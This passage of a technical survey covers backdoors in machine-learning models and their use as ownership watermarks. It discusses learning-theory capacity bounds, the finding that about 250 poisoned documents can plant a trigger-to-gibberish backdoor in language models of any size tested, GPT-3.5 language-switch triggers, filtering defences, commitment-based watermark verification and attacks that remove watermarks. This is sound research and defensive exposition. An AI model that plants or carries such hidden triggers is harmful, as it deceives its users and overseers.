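A backdoor that slightly reduces accuracy is still possible when the capacity is zero. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learner chooses a threshold, and points below the true threshold of 0.5 are positive. Any other threshold mislabels a nonzero fraction of inputs, so the capacity is zero. Suppose also that a patch squeezes all the negative points into the interval between 0.5 and 0.500001, and the attacker adds 100 of these patched points to the training set with positive labels. If the training set has 10,000 clean examples, the chance that none falls in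 that interval is 99%. In that case, the learner picks a threshold above all 100 poisoned points, which mislabels about 99% of patched inputs and hardly any ordinary ones. The theorem still holds because, with enough clean examples, some would fall in the interval and no threshold would fit all the data, though a real training set may never be that large.

### Three classes of rules

Manoj and Blum calculate the capacity for three simple classes. The first generalises the plane example to linear rules on d coordinates. If the data lie in an s-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least d − s. A rule can have any weight in each of the d − s directions perpendicular to the data without changing its answers on ordinary inputs, and a patch can push inputs in that direction. With 1,000 coordinates and data in a 600-dimensional subspace, the class has room for at least 400 backdoors. The dark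 corner pixel in Gu and colleagues' digit images was one such unused direction.

The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused, because if d is large enough, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the data and works as a trigger. Manoj and Blum prove this for d of order s·ln(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the margin, the smallest distance between the data and the true boundary. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) lowers the required order to (s + ln(1/δ))/γ². For s = 100 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, that is a drop from about 921/γ² to about 105/γ².

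The second class consists of halfspaces, which are linear rules whose boundary passes through the origin. This time the data fill a convex body, a solid shape without dents or holes, and every small ball inside it has positive probability. The capacity is zero. Tilting the boundary in any way changes the labels of a wedge of the body, and ordinary inputs fall in that wedge with positive probability. (Manoj and Blum leave out points that lie exactly on the true boundary.)

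The third class shows that a backdoor can fit even when the data leave no part of the input space empty. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, the true labels change sign at most s times, and the learner's rules may change sign up to d times. The capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because giving one point a different label from its neighbours takes two extra sign changes, and a single point has probability zero. If s = 1 and d = 10, there is room for at least four such exceptions.

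Even when there is spare capacity, a learner can detect some poisoning by limiting the length of the weight vector. Suppose every ordinary input has a score of at least 1 in the correct direction, and the patch moves inputs no further than the margin γ. For a backdoored rule to meet the same standard on patched inputs, adding the patch must raise some input's score from −1 or less to at least 1. Over a distance of at most γ, that requires weights of length at least 2/γ, whereas length 1/γ is enough for the clean data. If the length is limited to 1/γ, no rule fits a sufficiently poisoned training set, which shows that something is wrong. This test requires knowing the clean margin, and the evidence is weaker for large triggers. In the plane example, the best achievable margin falls from 1 to 0.83 when the patch adds (0, 3), but only to 0.998 when it adds (0, 30).

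### Why the number of poisoned examples matters

The number of poisoned examples that suffices for an attack is of order

(1/ε)(VC(H) + ln(1/δ)),

where VC(H) is the VC dimension. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in it. Because some rule fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, the learner never has to choose between them, and extra clean data cannot outvote the poison.

For a finite class, Blumer and colleagues' bound also applies to the poisoned examples. In the earlier example with about a million rules, 1,847 poisoned examples are enough if some rule fits all the training examples, clean and poisoned. The guarantee is the same whether they are added to 10,000 clean examples, where they make up 16% of the training set, or to a billion, where they make up less than 0.0002%.

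Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in large language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

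They measured the backdoor by comparing the perplexity of each model's output after 300 prompts, with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. No attack succeeded with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Larger models were no harder to poison, even though those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. In Anthropic's published results, the final rise was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 for the other three.

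The runs with different amounts of text test the theory most closely, because they keep the model size fixed. The 600-million-weight model started producing gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it was trained on half the usual amount of text, the usual amount, or double.

It is harder to explain why the required number of documents stays constant across model sizes. Manoj and Blum's bound grows with the VC dimension, which is normally larger for larger networks, so it would allow the required number to grow too. The bound gives only a sufficient number, so it is consistent with a constant requirement but doesn't predict one. Manoj and Blum note that arguments from VC dimension fail to explain how neural networks generalise. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by extra clean text.

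They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned trained models. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to learn to switch from English to German after a trigger in over 80% of cases, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a curve fitted to these results, the required number grows like ln ln n for a dataset of size n, which rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 between n = 1,000 and n = 100,000. The researchers caution that many other curves would fit equally well.

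But the number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the model is trained. With 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step also made each one less effective. Empirical risk minimisation leaves out both factors because it specifies only which rule fits the data, not how the learner reaches it.

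It is unclear whether the result extends to larger models or more complex behaviours, since the largest model tested had 13 billion weights and the backdoor only made it produce gibberish. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety training. Backdoors that are easy to plant may also be easy to remove. When the team trained their backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers, the trigger's success rate fell below 30%.

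### Filtering the training data

A learner who suspects poisoning could try to delete the poisoned examples or to learn a rule that no permitted patch can fool. Manoj and Blum show that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm for either task gives an algorithm for the other. They use the robust error of a rule, the probability that at least one permitted patch makes it mislabel an input.

Robust learning follows easily from filtering. Suppose at most a third of the training set is poisoned, and a filter removes enough of the poison while keeping nearly all the clean examples. If the learner then picks the rule with the lowest robust error on the remaining examples, and there are enough of them, that rule also has low robust error on new inputs.

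In the other direction, the learner splits the training set at random into two halves and trains a robust rule on each. It then deletes every example whose label disagrees with the rule trained on the other half. A robust rule gives a patched input its true label rather than the attacker's, so this step removes nearly all the poisoned examples, along with the few clean ones that the rule gets wrong. The proof allows at most a sixth of the training set to be poisoned. It also needs a robust learner that can tolerate twice the actual poisoned fraction, partly because one half may receive more than half of the poisoned examples.

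Robust training can also reveal that poison is present. In the plane example, a robust rule must label (−1, 3) negative, so it can't fit the poisoned example. In general, if even the best rule has high robust error on the training set, the learner should reject the data. If the error is low and there are enough examples, the rule is safe to use. When Manoj and Blum tried this on handwritten digits, the robust error on the training data rose with the share of poisoned examples.

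These results assume that the learner knows which patches leave true labels unchanged, even though it doesn't know f. They also require the robust-error problem to have finite VC dimension, which a finite VC dimension for H doesn't guarantee. The equivalence is about how much data the two tasks need, and it extends to running time only if the learner can minimise robust error efficiently. This is possible for linear rules with some families of patches but may be infeasible in other cases.

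For photographs, knowing the patches is a strong assumption. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. In one experiment, the training set included pictures of cats with hats pasted onto them, still labelled "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the model more likely to answer "cat". Deleting mislabelled examples would not remove the hats, because these labels were correct, whereas Manoj and Blum's attacker always uses wrong ones. Some triggers exist without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary image classifier answer "tennis ball".

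The researchers instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on inputs that also have it. Their filter removes the training examples with the strongest feature. Finding a trigger in a trained model without the training data is a separate problem.

### Room for a watermark

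An owner who wants a watermark controls all of the model's training and can do more than add examples, but the model's class must still contain a rule that is right on the task and wrong on the triggers. If the trigger set is a list of particular inputs, each memorized set can be a single input. With two labels, a capacity of 100 for the chosen inputs guarantees that the owner can give 100 triggers any labels. A smaller capacity may still be enough for one particular choice of labels.

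The networks that Adi and colleagues used learned the labels of 100 abstract images without losing accuracy, so they had enough spare capacity for at least that one set of labels. Nobody has calculated the networks' memorization capacity.

The owner also needs fewer examples than an attacker. The spam filter has to respond to the special character in emails that weren't in its training data, so the attacker needs enough poisoned examples for the PAC guarantee. The owner tests the model on the same triggers used in training, so one example of each can be enough, though it may have to be repeated many times during training.

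People other than the owner can also use a model's spare capacity. In the linear example with room for at least 400 backdoors, an owner who uses 100 of the unused directions leaves at least 300 for a buyer or a supplier of training data. The owner's backdoor may also be easy to erase. In the plane example, anyone who has the weights (1, 1) and knows that ordinary inputs have a second coordinate of zero can change the weights to (1, 0). This removes the backdoor without changing any ordinary answer, and it doesn't require knowing the trigger. An owner therefore needs a backdoor that others can't easily separate from what the model uses for its task, and memorization capacity does not measure that.

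## Turning a backdoor into a watermark

Since anyone can collect a model's existing answers and present them as a secret list, an owner has to show that they chose the triggers and labels before anyone else had the model. The owner also has to keep them secret until a dispute arises. Adi and colleagues meet both requirements with commitments, a standard cryptographic tool.

### Commitments

A commitment works like a sealed envelope that the sender hands over now and opens later. A commitment scheme consists of two algorithms:

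- Com(x, r) takes a value x and a random string r, and outputs a commitment c.
- Open(c, x, r) outputs 1 if x and r match c, and 0 if they don't.

The sender publishes c and keeps x and r. To open the commitment, the sender reveals x and r, and anyone can then run Open.

The scheme is hiding if c gives no useful information about the sender's secret x. It is binding if no efficient algorithm can find a second pair that opens the same c, which stops the sender from swapping x for another secret.

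Adi and colleagues suggest building commitments from a cryptographic hash function, whose output is infeasible to reverse. The owner must hash a trigger's label together with a long random string. If the owner published the hash of the label alone, anyone could hash the names of all ten classes and see which one matched. With the string included, they would have to guess the string as well.

The watermark proof needs a statistically hiding commitment scheme, in which c reveals almost nothing about x even to someone with unlimited computing power. This weakens the binding property because c is compatible with almost any x. Other openings must therefore exist, and the scheme is binding only because nobody has the computing power to find them. This tradeoff suits a watermark because the commitments may stay public for many years while computers improve.

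### KeyGen, Mark and Verify

The owner runs KeyGen before releasing the model:

1. Run SampleBackdoor, a randomised algorithm that outputs a backdoor b = (T, T_L) with n triggers.
2. Draw 2n random strings, one for each trigger and one for each label, and use them to compute 2n commitments.
3. Output the marking key mk, which contains the backdoor and the random strings, and the verification key vk, which contains the commitments.

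The owner keeps mk secret and publishes vk somewhere that records the date, such as a blockchain. Adi and colleagues require vk to be public before anyone runs Verify, but that deadline may be too late. A thief could study a stolen model, build a key around its existing answers, and publish that key before asking for verification. *MeMark* (2026), which describes a watermark for spiking neural networks (networks whose units communicate in pulses), addresses this by requiring the owner to commit to the key before publishing the model.

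Mark(M, mk) reads the backdoor b from the marking key mk, runs Backdoor(O^f, b, M) and outputs the marked model M̂. This step does not use the random strings or commitments, so M̂ contains no trace of them. A buyer of M̂ has its weights and the public commitments, but not the triggers.

If there is a dispute, the owner gives mk to a judge, who runs Verify(mk, vk, M) on the suspect model M:

1. Check that every trigger's label is wrong, so that T_L(x) ≠ f(x). If any label is correct, output 0.
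2. Check that all 2n commitments in vk open to the triggers and labels in mk. If any fails to open, output 0.
3. Run the suspect model on every trigger. If it gives the chosen label on all but at most ε|T| of them, output 1. Otherwise, output 0.

Without the first check, a claimant could commit to ordinary photographs with their correct labels, and every accurate model would pass. A person has to do the first check, standing in for f. The last check requires only black-box access to the model.

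### An example

Suppose a company has an image classifier with ten classes and chooses ε = 0.1. In January, it draws ten abstract images and a random label for each, such as "automobile" for the first and "frog" for the second. The company then draws 20 random strings, computes 20 commitments and posts them on a dated public register. Anyone can read the register, but the entries look like noise.

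In February, the company trains its classifier on ordinary photographs and the ten images, then checks that the classifier has learned all ten labels. It begins selling the classifier in March.

In the autumn, the company finds a website that offers a suspiciously similar service. The company gives a judge the ten images, their labels and the 20 random strings. The judge sees nothing from the ten classes in any of the images, so every label counts as wrong. The judge then runs Open 20 times and confirms that the values match the entries from January. Next, the judge uploads the images to the website, which returns the committed label for nine of them but classifies the second as a deer. With ten triggers and ε = 0.1, Verify allows one miss, so it outputs 1 and the judge accepts the claim.

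If an unrelated model has a one in ten chance of matching each of ten random labels, independently of the others, it has about a one in 110 million chance of matching at least nine.

The claim would have failed if the model had missed a second trigger. The company could not have fixed this by changing "frog" to "deer" afterwards, because the new label would not open the January commitment. Verify tolerates one miss by the model here, but it does not tolerate any bad triggers in the owner's key. If one image had looked like a frog to the judge and had the label "frog", the first check would have rejected the whole key, even if the other nine triggers were good.

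### What the 2018 theorem guarantees

Adi and colleagues require five properties of a watermark:

- Correctness: a model that the owner has marked passes Verify with the owner's keys.
- Preserved function: the marked model is about as accurate as the unmarked one.
- Unremovability: someone who has the marked model and vk can't produce an equally accurate model that fails Verify.
- Non-trivial ownership: nobody can prepare keys in advance that will match a model they haven't seen.
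- Unforgeability: someone who has vk but not mk can't use vk to claim a model.

Their theorem assumes that the number of meaningful inputs grows faster than any polynomial in n, that a statistically hiding commitment scheme exists, and that a strong backdoor exists. A backdoor is strong if SampleBackdoor draws at least n triggers, two independent draws share a trigger with only negligible probability, and the backdoor is persistent, meaning that removing it without knowing T is no easier than training an accurate model afresh. Under these assumptions, KeyGen, Mark and Verify form a watermarking scheme that is privately verifiable, meaning that whoever runs Verify sees the marking key. The owner therefore has to trust that person to keep the key secret.

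The theorem turns any strong backdoor into a watermark, but it does not prove that a particular neural network can contain a strong backdoor.

Correctness holds because every check in Verify passes. The labels are wrong by the definition of a backdoor, and the commitments open because the owner computed them from the same triggers, labels and random strings. Since M̂ is backdoored, it departs from T_L on at most a fraction ε of the triggers, which Verify allows. The formal definition requires success with probability 1, so it assumes that Backdoor never fails. In practice, the model might not learn enough of the triggers during training, but the owner can test for this before selling it.

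The proof of preserved function uses the same error count that explained why an accuracy test misses a backdoor. M̂ is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the meaningful inputs outside T, and the triggers add at most n errors, so its total error rate is at most

ε + n/|D̄|.

This step of the proof requires D̄ to be so large. If D̄ had only n³ members, the extra term would be 1/n², which is not negligible.

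The bound does not quite guarantee that marking preserves the model's function. Suppose ε is 0.1 but the unmarked model is wrong on only 1% of inputs. A marked model that is wrong on 10% satisfies the bound, even though its error rate is ten times the unmarked model's. Only measurements can show how much accuracy a model loses in practice when it is marked.

### Accuracy with and without the mark

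Adi and colleagues made these measurements in 2018 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. They trained the marked networks from scratch, using their 100 abstract images as triggers. ImageNet, the largest of their three datasets, has about 1.3 million training images.

| Dataset | Test accuracy, no mark | Test accuracy, marked | Triggers matched, no mark | Triggers matched, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
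| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0% | 100% |

The marked networks learned every trigger, and their accuracy differed from that of the unmarked ones by +0.39, −0.34 and −0.13 percentage points. These differences may be chance, since Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks differed by up to 1.4 points when only the random seed changed. So the mark probably didn't improve the CIFAR-10 network, but there is no sign that it did much harm to any of the three.

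Each training step on the CIFAR datasets used 100 ordinary images and two triggers. With 50,000 training images, each trigger appeared about ten times per pass through the data and about 600 times over the 60 passes of training, compared with 60 times for an ordinary image. The team also tried four and eight triggers per step, but two gave the best results.

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) adapts this recipe to classifiers that represent data as very long vectors. The owner generates the triggers and their random labels from a secret key, and can reproduce them later with the same key. The owner also chooses a ratio ρ, and each of K triggers appears about ρN/K times among N ordinary training examples. For the CIFAR datasets, two triggers per 100 ordinary images (ρ = 0.02) gives the same ten appearances per pass.

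### Why a verdict uses up the key

Anyone who learns the marking key can train the model on the triggers with different labels until it no longer gives the committed answers. Adi and colleagues describe the problem in their conference slides as "Proving ownership gives WM away", where WM is the watermark. An earlier verdict would stand, but other people with stolen copies could now remove the mark, and the owner would have no secret left with which to prove ownership against them.

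Adi and colleagues consider this acceptable when a trusted judge handles the dispute. Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, see it as an obstacle to litigation because the owner may have to disclose the evidence to several parties. These would presumably include the accused, who has the strongest motive to remove the mark.

One remedy is to embed several trigger sets, each with its own commitments, and reveal only one in each dispute. Ten sets of 100 triggers would be enough for ten disputes. If the owner draws each set's images and labels independently of the other sets, revealing one gives no information about the rest. But each set takes up some of the model's spare capacity, and too many would reduce its accuracy.

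### Proving ownership without showing the triggers

The other remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), a dishonest prover can't convince the verifier of a false one (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true (zero-knowledge). Cryptographers define zero-knowledge precisely using a simulator, an efficient algorithm that produces realistic transcripts of the conversation without knowing the prover's secret. Since the verifier could have run the simulator alone, the real conversation teaches them nothing beyond the fact that the statement is true.

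In principle, the owner could prove in zero knowledge that Verify outputs 1. But Verify first checks whether the triggers' labels are wrong, and a person has to look at the triggers to judge that, so they would no longer be secret.

Adi and colleagues get around this with a technique called cut-and-choose. The owner prepares 4n triggers instead of n, with a pair of commitments for each. A coin toss for each trigger decides whether the owner must open its pair. The verifier checks that every opened trigger, about half of the total, has a wrong label. The owner keeps the rest secret and uses only those to mark the model.

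A dishonest owner might include some triggers with correct labels, since any accurate model would match those. The trick works only if none of them is opened, which has probability 2^(−k) for k such triggers. If n = 100, the owner commits to 400 triggers and keeps about 200 secret, and the chance of hiding more than 100 correctly labelled ones is at most 2^(−101). At least half of the secret triggers are therefore almost certainly genuine.

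The owner can compute the coin tosses by hashing vk, so no verifier needs to be present, and anyone can later repeat the calculation. Any change to a commitment produces a completely different set of tosses, so the owner can't pick the outcome, but they can try again with new commitments as often as they like. Hiding 20 correctly labelled triggers would take about a million attempts, which is easy for a computer, whereas hiding more than 100 would take over 10^30 attempts. This is why the guarantee covers only half of the secret triggers.

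In a dispute, the verifier repeats the hash calculation and checks the opened triggers. The two sides then write the remaining checks as a circuit, a fixed sequence of simple logical operations. The circuit outputs 1 if the secret triggers open their commitments and the suspect model gives the chosen label on all but a fraction ε of those triggers. The owner then proves in zero knowledge that they know triggers, labels and random strings for which the circuit outputs 1.

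The result is slightly weaker than that of the private test. With n = 100 and ε = 0.05, the model may miss 10 of the 200 secret triggers. If only 100 of the triggers are genuine, all 10 misses could be among them, which gives an error rate of 10%, or 2ε. Preparing more triggers at the start brings this rate closer to ε.

A more serious practical problem is that both sides need the suspect model's weights to write the circuit. An owner who can only send images to a website can run the private test with a judge, but can't produce this proof unless a court first makes the operator hand over the model.

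### Zero-knowledge ownership proofs since 2018

Adi and colleagues left an efficient proof of this kind as an open problem. Five years later, Sheybani and colleagues built what they describe as the first complete system for proving ownership of a neural network in zero knowledge. For a small CIFAR-10 network, a desktop computer produced a proof of about 127 bytes in 11.2 seconds and checked it in one millisecond. A trusted party also had to run a one-time setup, which took 32 seconds. For a network that reads handwritten digits, producing the proof took 45 seconds and checking it took 29 milliseconds.

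However, their system proves the presence of a different kind of watermark, a 32-bit string in the network's internal activity rather than chosen labels in its output. In their tests, this string was in the first hidden layer, so the proof covered only the start of the network's computation. A mark in a deeper layer would take longer to prove.

They also assume that the owner follows the protocol. In the circuit they describe, the triggers, the 32-bit string and the matrix that extracts it are all private inputs, and no commitment ties them to an earlier date. A dishonest claimant could pick any triggers and matrix, see which 32 bits come out of someone else's model, and prove that the model contains those bits. Dated commitments like the ones in the 2018 scheme would prevent this.

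Proving that a network gives particular labels requires proving its whole computation, and such proofs have also become much faster. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives times for VGG-16, an image classifier with about 15 million weights. The zkCNN system needed 88.3 seconds for a proof, and the later zkPyTorch needed 2.2 seconds per image. At those rates, 200 secret triggers would take nearly five hours with zkCNN but just over seven minutes with zkPyTorch. This rough estimate leaves out the time needed to open the commitments, but it suggests that the 2018 protocol is now practical for networks of that size.

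Proofs take more computation for language models. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens takes 803 seconds on one graphics processor. Their review also lists a much higher speed, reported by the vendor of a system called Attestable, of 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4. They warn that the figures are not directly comparable because the hardware and security levels differ. In all these systems, checking a proof takes little computation, and whoever produces the proof does nearly all the work.

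*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product, and judged the cost for the most advanced models to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. That judgement concerns a service that attaches a proof to every answer, whereas an ownership dispute needs a few hundred proofs once. Even at 803 seconds each, 200 proofs would take less than two days on one processor.

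Some owners may want to hide the weights rather than the triggers. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this without altering the model. The owner publishes a short hash computed from the model's refusal vector, a pattern in its internal activity connected with refusing requests. The owner then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the hash came from their private weights.

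### The MPAI specification

Adi and colleagues' method now appears, without its cryptography, in *Neural Network Watermarking – Technologies* (MPAI, 2026), a technical specification that evaluates three ways of tracing neural networks. MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence), a non-profit standards organisation, released version 1.0 for public comment in February 2026. In May, it gave the specification final approval and decided to submit it to the standards body IEEE for adoption. The IEEE (2026) has already adopted MPAI's earlier standard on how to evaluate such methods.

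Two of the three methods work on the network's weights. The third, "Trigger-Based Watermarking", trains a network on ordinary data and unrelated images with random labels. The specification cites the 2018 paper for the details. The key is the set of these trigger images and their labels.

MPAI tested this method on CIFAR-10 with two networks, VGG16 and ResNet8. Both learned all the triggers. Depending on the settings, the mark changed the classification error by 7% to 28% in relative terms, a measure that doesn't distinguish increases from decreases. By the same measure, the 2018 CIFAR-10 result, a drop in error from 6.58% to 6.19%, is a change of about 6%. Marking lengthened training by 63%, compared with 17% for one of the weight-based methods and nothing for the other.

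The specification counts the mark as present if the network matches more than 40% of the triggers, a much lower threshold than the 1 − ε in Verify. With 100 triggers and random labels from ten classes, an unrelated model would pass with a probability below one in 10^13, if its matches are independent. The lower threshold therefore adds little risk of a false match and lets the owner recognise a model that has lost over half of its triggers. In MPAI's tests, both networks still matched every trigger after ten more passes of ordinary training. Setting half of the weights to zero left ResNet8 matching only 30% of the triggers, but it also raised the network's classification error by 161%.

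The specification explicitly leaves out cryptographic tools. It covers the training in Mark and the last check in Verify, but not the commitments or the check that the labels are wrong. A company that follows the specification can mark a model and detect the mark, but to prove that it chose the triggers before anyone else had the model, it would still have to publish dated commitments.

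## Whether the watermark can be removed

Unremovability is the hardest of the five watermark properties to establish because it depends on how neural networks behave when someone tries to change them. Adi and colleagues derive it from persistency, the assumption that removing a backdoor without knowing its triggers is no easier than training a new model from scratch. Their formal statement of this assumption needs some correction before it can support the proof.

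### Persistency

The printed definition considers an algorithm A that receives the oracle for f and a backdoored, ε-accurate model M̂, and in time t outputs another ε-accurate model that is "at least (1 − ε) accurate on b". The backdoor b is persistent if A also outputs an ε-accurate model in time t when it starts from any other model N. The idea is that an algorithm that succeeds even from a useless N is training a new model rather than repairing M̂.

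The phrase "accurate on b" is ambiguous, but it must mean that the new model gives the triggers their true labels, and the proof describes them as "classified correctly". If it meant the chosen labels, the backdoor would still be there, and an algorithm that returns M̂ unchanged would qualify. Persistency would then require that algorithm to turn a useless N into an accurate model, which is impossible. However, no model can be accurate on an abstract image in the true-label sense, because such an image has no true label. A more natural condition is that the new model fails Verify, which happens when it misses more than a fraction ε of the chosen labels.

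The definition is also too strict, because it applies to every algorithm that removes the backdoor. One such algorithm tests its input model on a few hundred labelled examples, then trains a new model from scratch if the input is accurate and returns a useless model otherwise. It removes the backdoor from M̂ but fails on an inaccurate N, so no backdoor is persistent under the definition as printed. A weaker condition avoids this problem by requiring only that if some algorithm can remove the backdoor in time t, then some algorithm, possibly a different one, can train an accurate model in about time t. The proof still works with this condition.

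### The game and the proof

In the unremovability game, the thief receives the marked model M̂, the verification key vk and the oracle for f. The thief wins by returning a model that is about as accurate as the unmarked one but makes Verify output 0.

The proof first shows that a thief who can remove the watermark with vk can also remove it without vk. It replaces the commitments in vk, one trigger at a time, with commitments to triggers and labels from an unrelated backdoor. Because the commitments are statistically hiding, the replacements together change the thief's chance of success by a negligible amount. For example, if each of 200 replacements changes the chance by at most 2^(−80), the total change is less than 2^(−72). After all the replacements, vk is unrelated to the backdoor in M̂, so the thief could have made such a key by running KeyGen.

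Persistency implies that if a thief can remove the mark in time t, then somebody can train an accurate model in about time t. The proof assumes that nobody can train one that quickly, so no thief can remove the mark in time t.

### The thief can always retrain

That last assumption is not part of the game, which lets the thief use any efficient algorithm. Train is efficient and needs only the oracle for f, which the thief has, so the thief can discard M̂ and run Train. The new model is accurate, but if the owner chose labels at random from ten classes, it matches only about a tenth of them. Verify then outputs 0, and the thief wins almost every time. No watermark can satisfy this definition if Train can learn the task.

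Adi and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary with unlimited computing power can always defeat the watermark by retraining, but an adversary limited to polynomial time can do so too. Their proof therefore assumes that the adversary's running time, t, is "a lot smaller" than the time Train takes. It shows only that, if the backdoor is persistent, an adversary can't remove the watermark in far less time than training takes, and it doesn't specify how much less. It also assumes that there is no much faster way of training, whether or not the owner knows of one.

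A guarantee of this kind could still be useful, since a thief who has to spend as much as an honest developer gains little by stealing. But the developer needs labelled data as well as training time. Collecting and labelling that data may cost more than computing in practice, and the thief in the game gets true labels for free. Adi and colleagues mention limiting the thief's access to f instead of the thief's time, but they don't develop this version.

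There is also no general reason to expect persistency. In Manoj and Blum's plane example, anyone with the weights could erase the backdoor in one step, no matter how long training took. Experiments are needed to determine whether removing a backdoor from a real network is easier than training the network.

### The 2018 experiments

Adi and colleagues simulated a thief who fine-tunes a stolen CIFAR network with as many images and as many passes through the data as the original training used. The thief either kept the existing last layer or replaced it with a randomly initialized one, then updated either that layer or the whole network. Networks trained from scratch with the triggers gave roughly the same trigger accuracy after all four kinds of fine-tuning. Networks that received the mark after ordinary training had looked equivalent before fine-tuning, but afterward they did no better and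 sometimes much worse. On CIFAR-100, their trigger accuracy collapsed when the thief reset the last layer and then updated every layer.

The team fine-tuned with the last learning rate from the original training, a hundredth of the initial one. Each step therefore changed the weights only slightly, which made this a mild attack.

They also tested transfer learning, which adapts a trained network to a new task. STL-10 in the table is another collection of photographs.

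| Original task → new task | Accuracy on the new task | Triggers still matched |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 81.87% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 → STL-10 | 77.3% | 62% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 90.53% | 24% |

A new task usually has different classes, so the adapted network can't output the original labels. To check the watermark on STL-10, the team replaced the network's new output layer with the original one, which the owner had saved. An owner can do this only with white-box access to the suspect model.

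With ε = 0.1, all three networks would fail Verify. Yet 24 matches out of 100 are strong evidence of copying when each label is one of a thousand. An unrelated network that matches each random label independently with probability 1/1,000 has a chance below one in 10^49 of matching at least 24. The choice of threshold therefore heavily affects whether a mark counts as removed.

### Removal without true labels

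A year later, Shafieinejad and colleagues responded directly to the 2018 claims in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*. They assume that the thief has unlabeled images of the kind the model classifies, but no triggers and none of the owner's training data. The thief uses the stolen model to label the images.

In the black-box version, the thief sends the model 20,000 to 30,000 images and trains a new network on its outputs, a method called distillation. Against a CIFAR-10 network marked with abstract images, this reduced trigger accuracy from nearly 100% to 20%. Across the three kinds of mark tested on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy fell by at most 3.7 percentage points. An unrelated model would match at least 20 of 100 random labels only about once in 500 tries, so a trace of the mark may have survived, but far too little to pass Verify. Distillation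 took 158 minutes, compared with 112 minutes for training the marked network.

In the white-box version, the thief starts from the stolen weights, applies strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) until the watermark fades, and then fine-tunes to recover the lost accuracy. This reached the same accuracy as distillation in 33 minutes. After 190 minutes, the loss in accuracy was only 0.9 points.

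These times don't clearly contradict the theorem. Distillation took longer than training, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The 33 minutes is 29% of the training time, which may not count as "a lot smaller". The attacks do violate persistency as printed, because a thief who started from a useless model would only learn its wrong answers. They also show that limiting access to f would not protect the owner. Without labels, this thief could not have trained a good model alone, but could still remove the mark from a stolen one. Shafieinejad and colleagues cite an industry survey in which data scientists spent around 80% of their time preparing and managing data, and a thief avoids most of that work.

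Their thief had as many images as the owner, since they split the training set in half. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, allowed the thief less data, but with true labels. Their method retrains the stolen model so that covering part of an image barely affects how the model represents it. They tested it on several kinds of mark, including a CIFAR-10 network with 100 unrelated images as triggers and an ordinary accuracy of 91.69%. The results for one version of the method were:

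| Share of training data available to the thief | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy lost (points) | Triggers still matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.12% | 4.57 | 15% |
| 20% | 89.06% | 2.63 | 14% |
| 40% | 89.55% | 2.14 | 17% |

Using more data preserved more accuracy but had little effect on the watermark. Watermarks based on unrelated images were harder to remove than those based on logos or noise patterns, which the method usually reduced to below 10%.

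Liu and colleagues also ran an earlier fine-tuning method, REFIT, at several learning rates, which helps explain the 2018 results. With 10% of the data and the lowest rate, the network still matched every trigger. At a rate five times higher, it matched 41% of them, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 86.49%. Surviving fine-tuning at a low learning rate is therefore weak evidence that a watermark will survive a thief who is willing to lose some accuracy.

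### Eleven schemes compared

Researchers had usually tested each new watermark against a few attacks of their own choosing. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) implemented eleven schemes and tested them against a common set of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The thief knew which scheme the owner had used but not the key, and both could choose the settings that suited them best.

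An attack succeeded only if it lowered accuracy by at most five points and brought the share of matching triggers below a threshold that few unmarked networks reach. For the 2018 scheme, this threshold was about 15% on CIFAR-10 and 0.66% on ImageNet. With 100 triggers, a single match on ImageNet was enough to count as a mark, so meeting this standard was much harder for a thief than making Verify fail.

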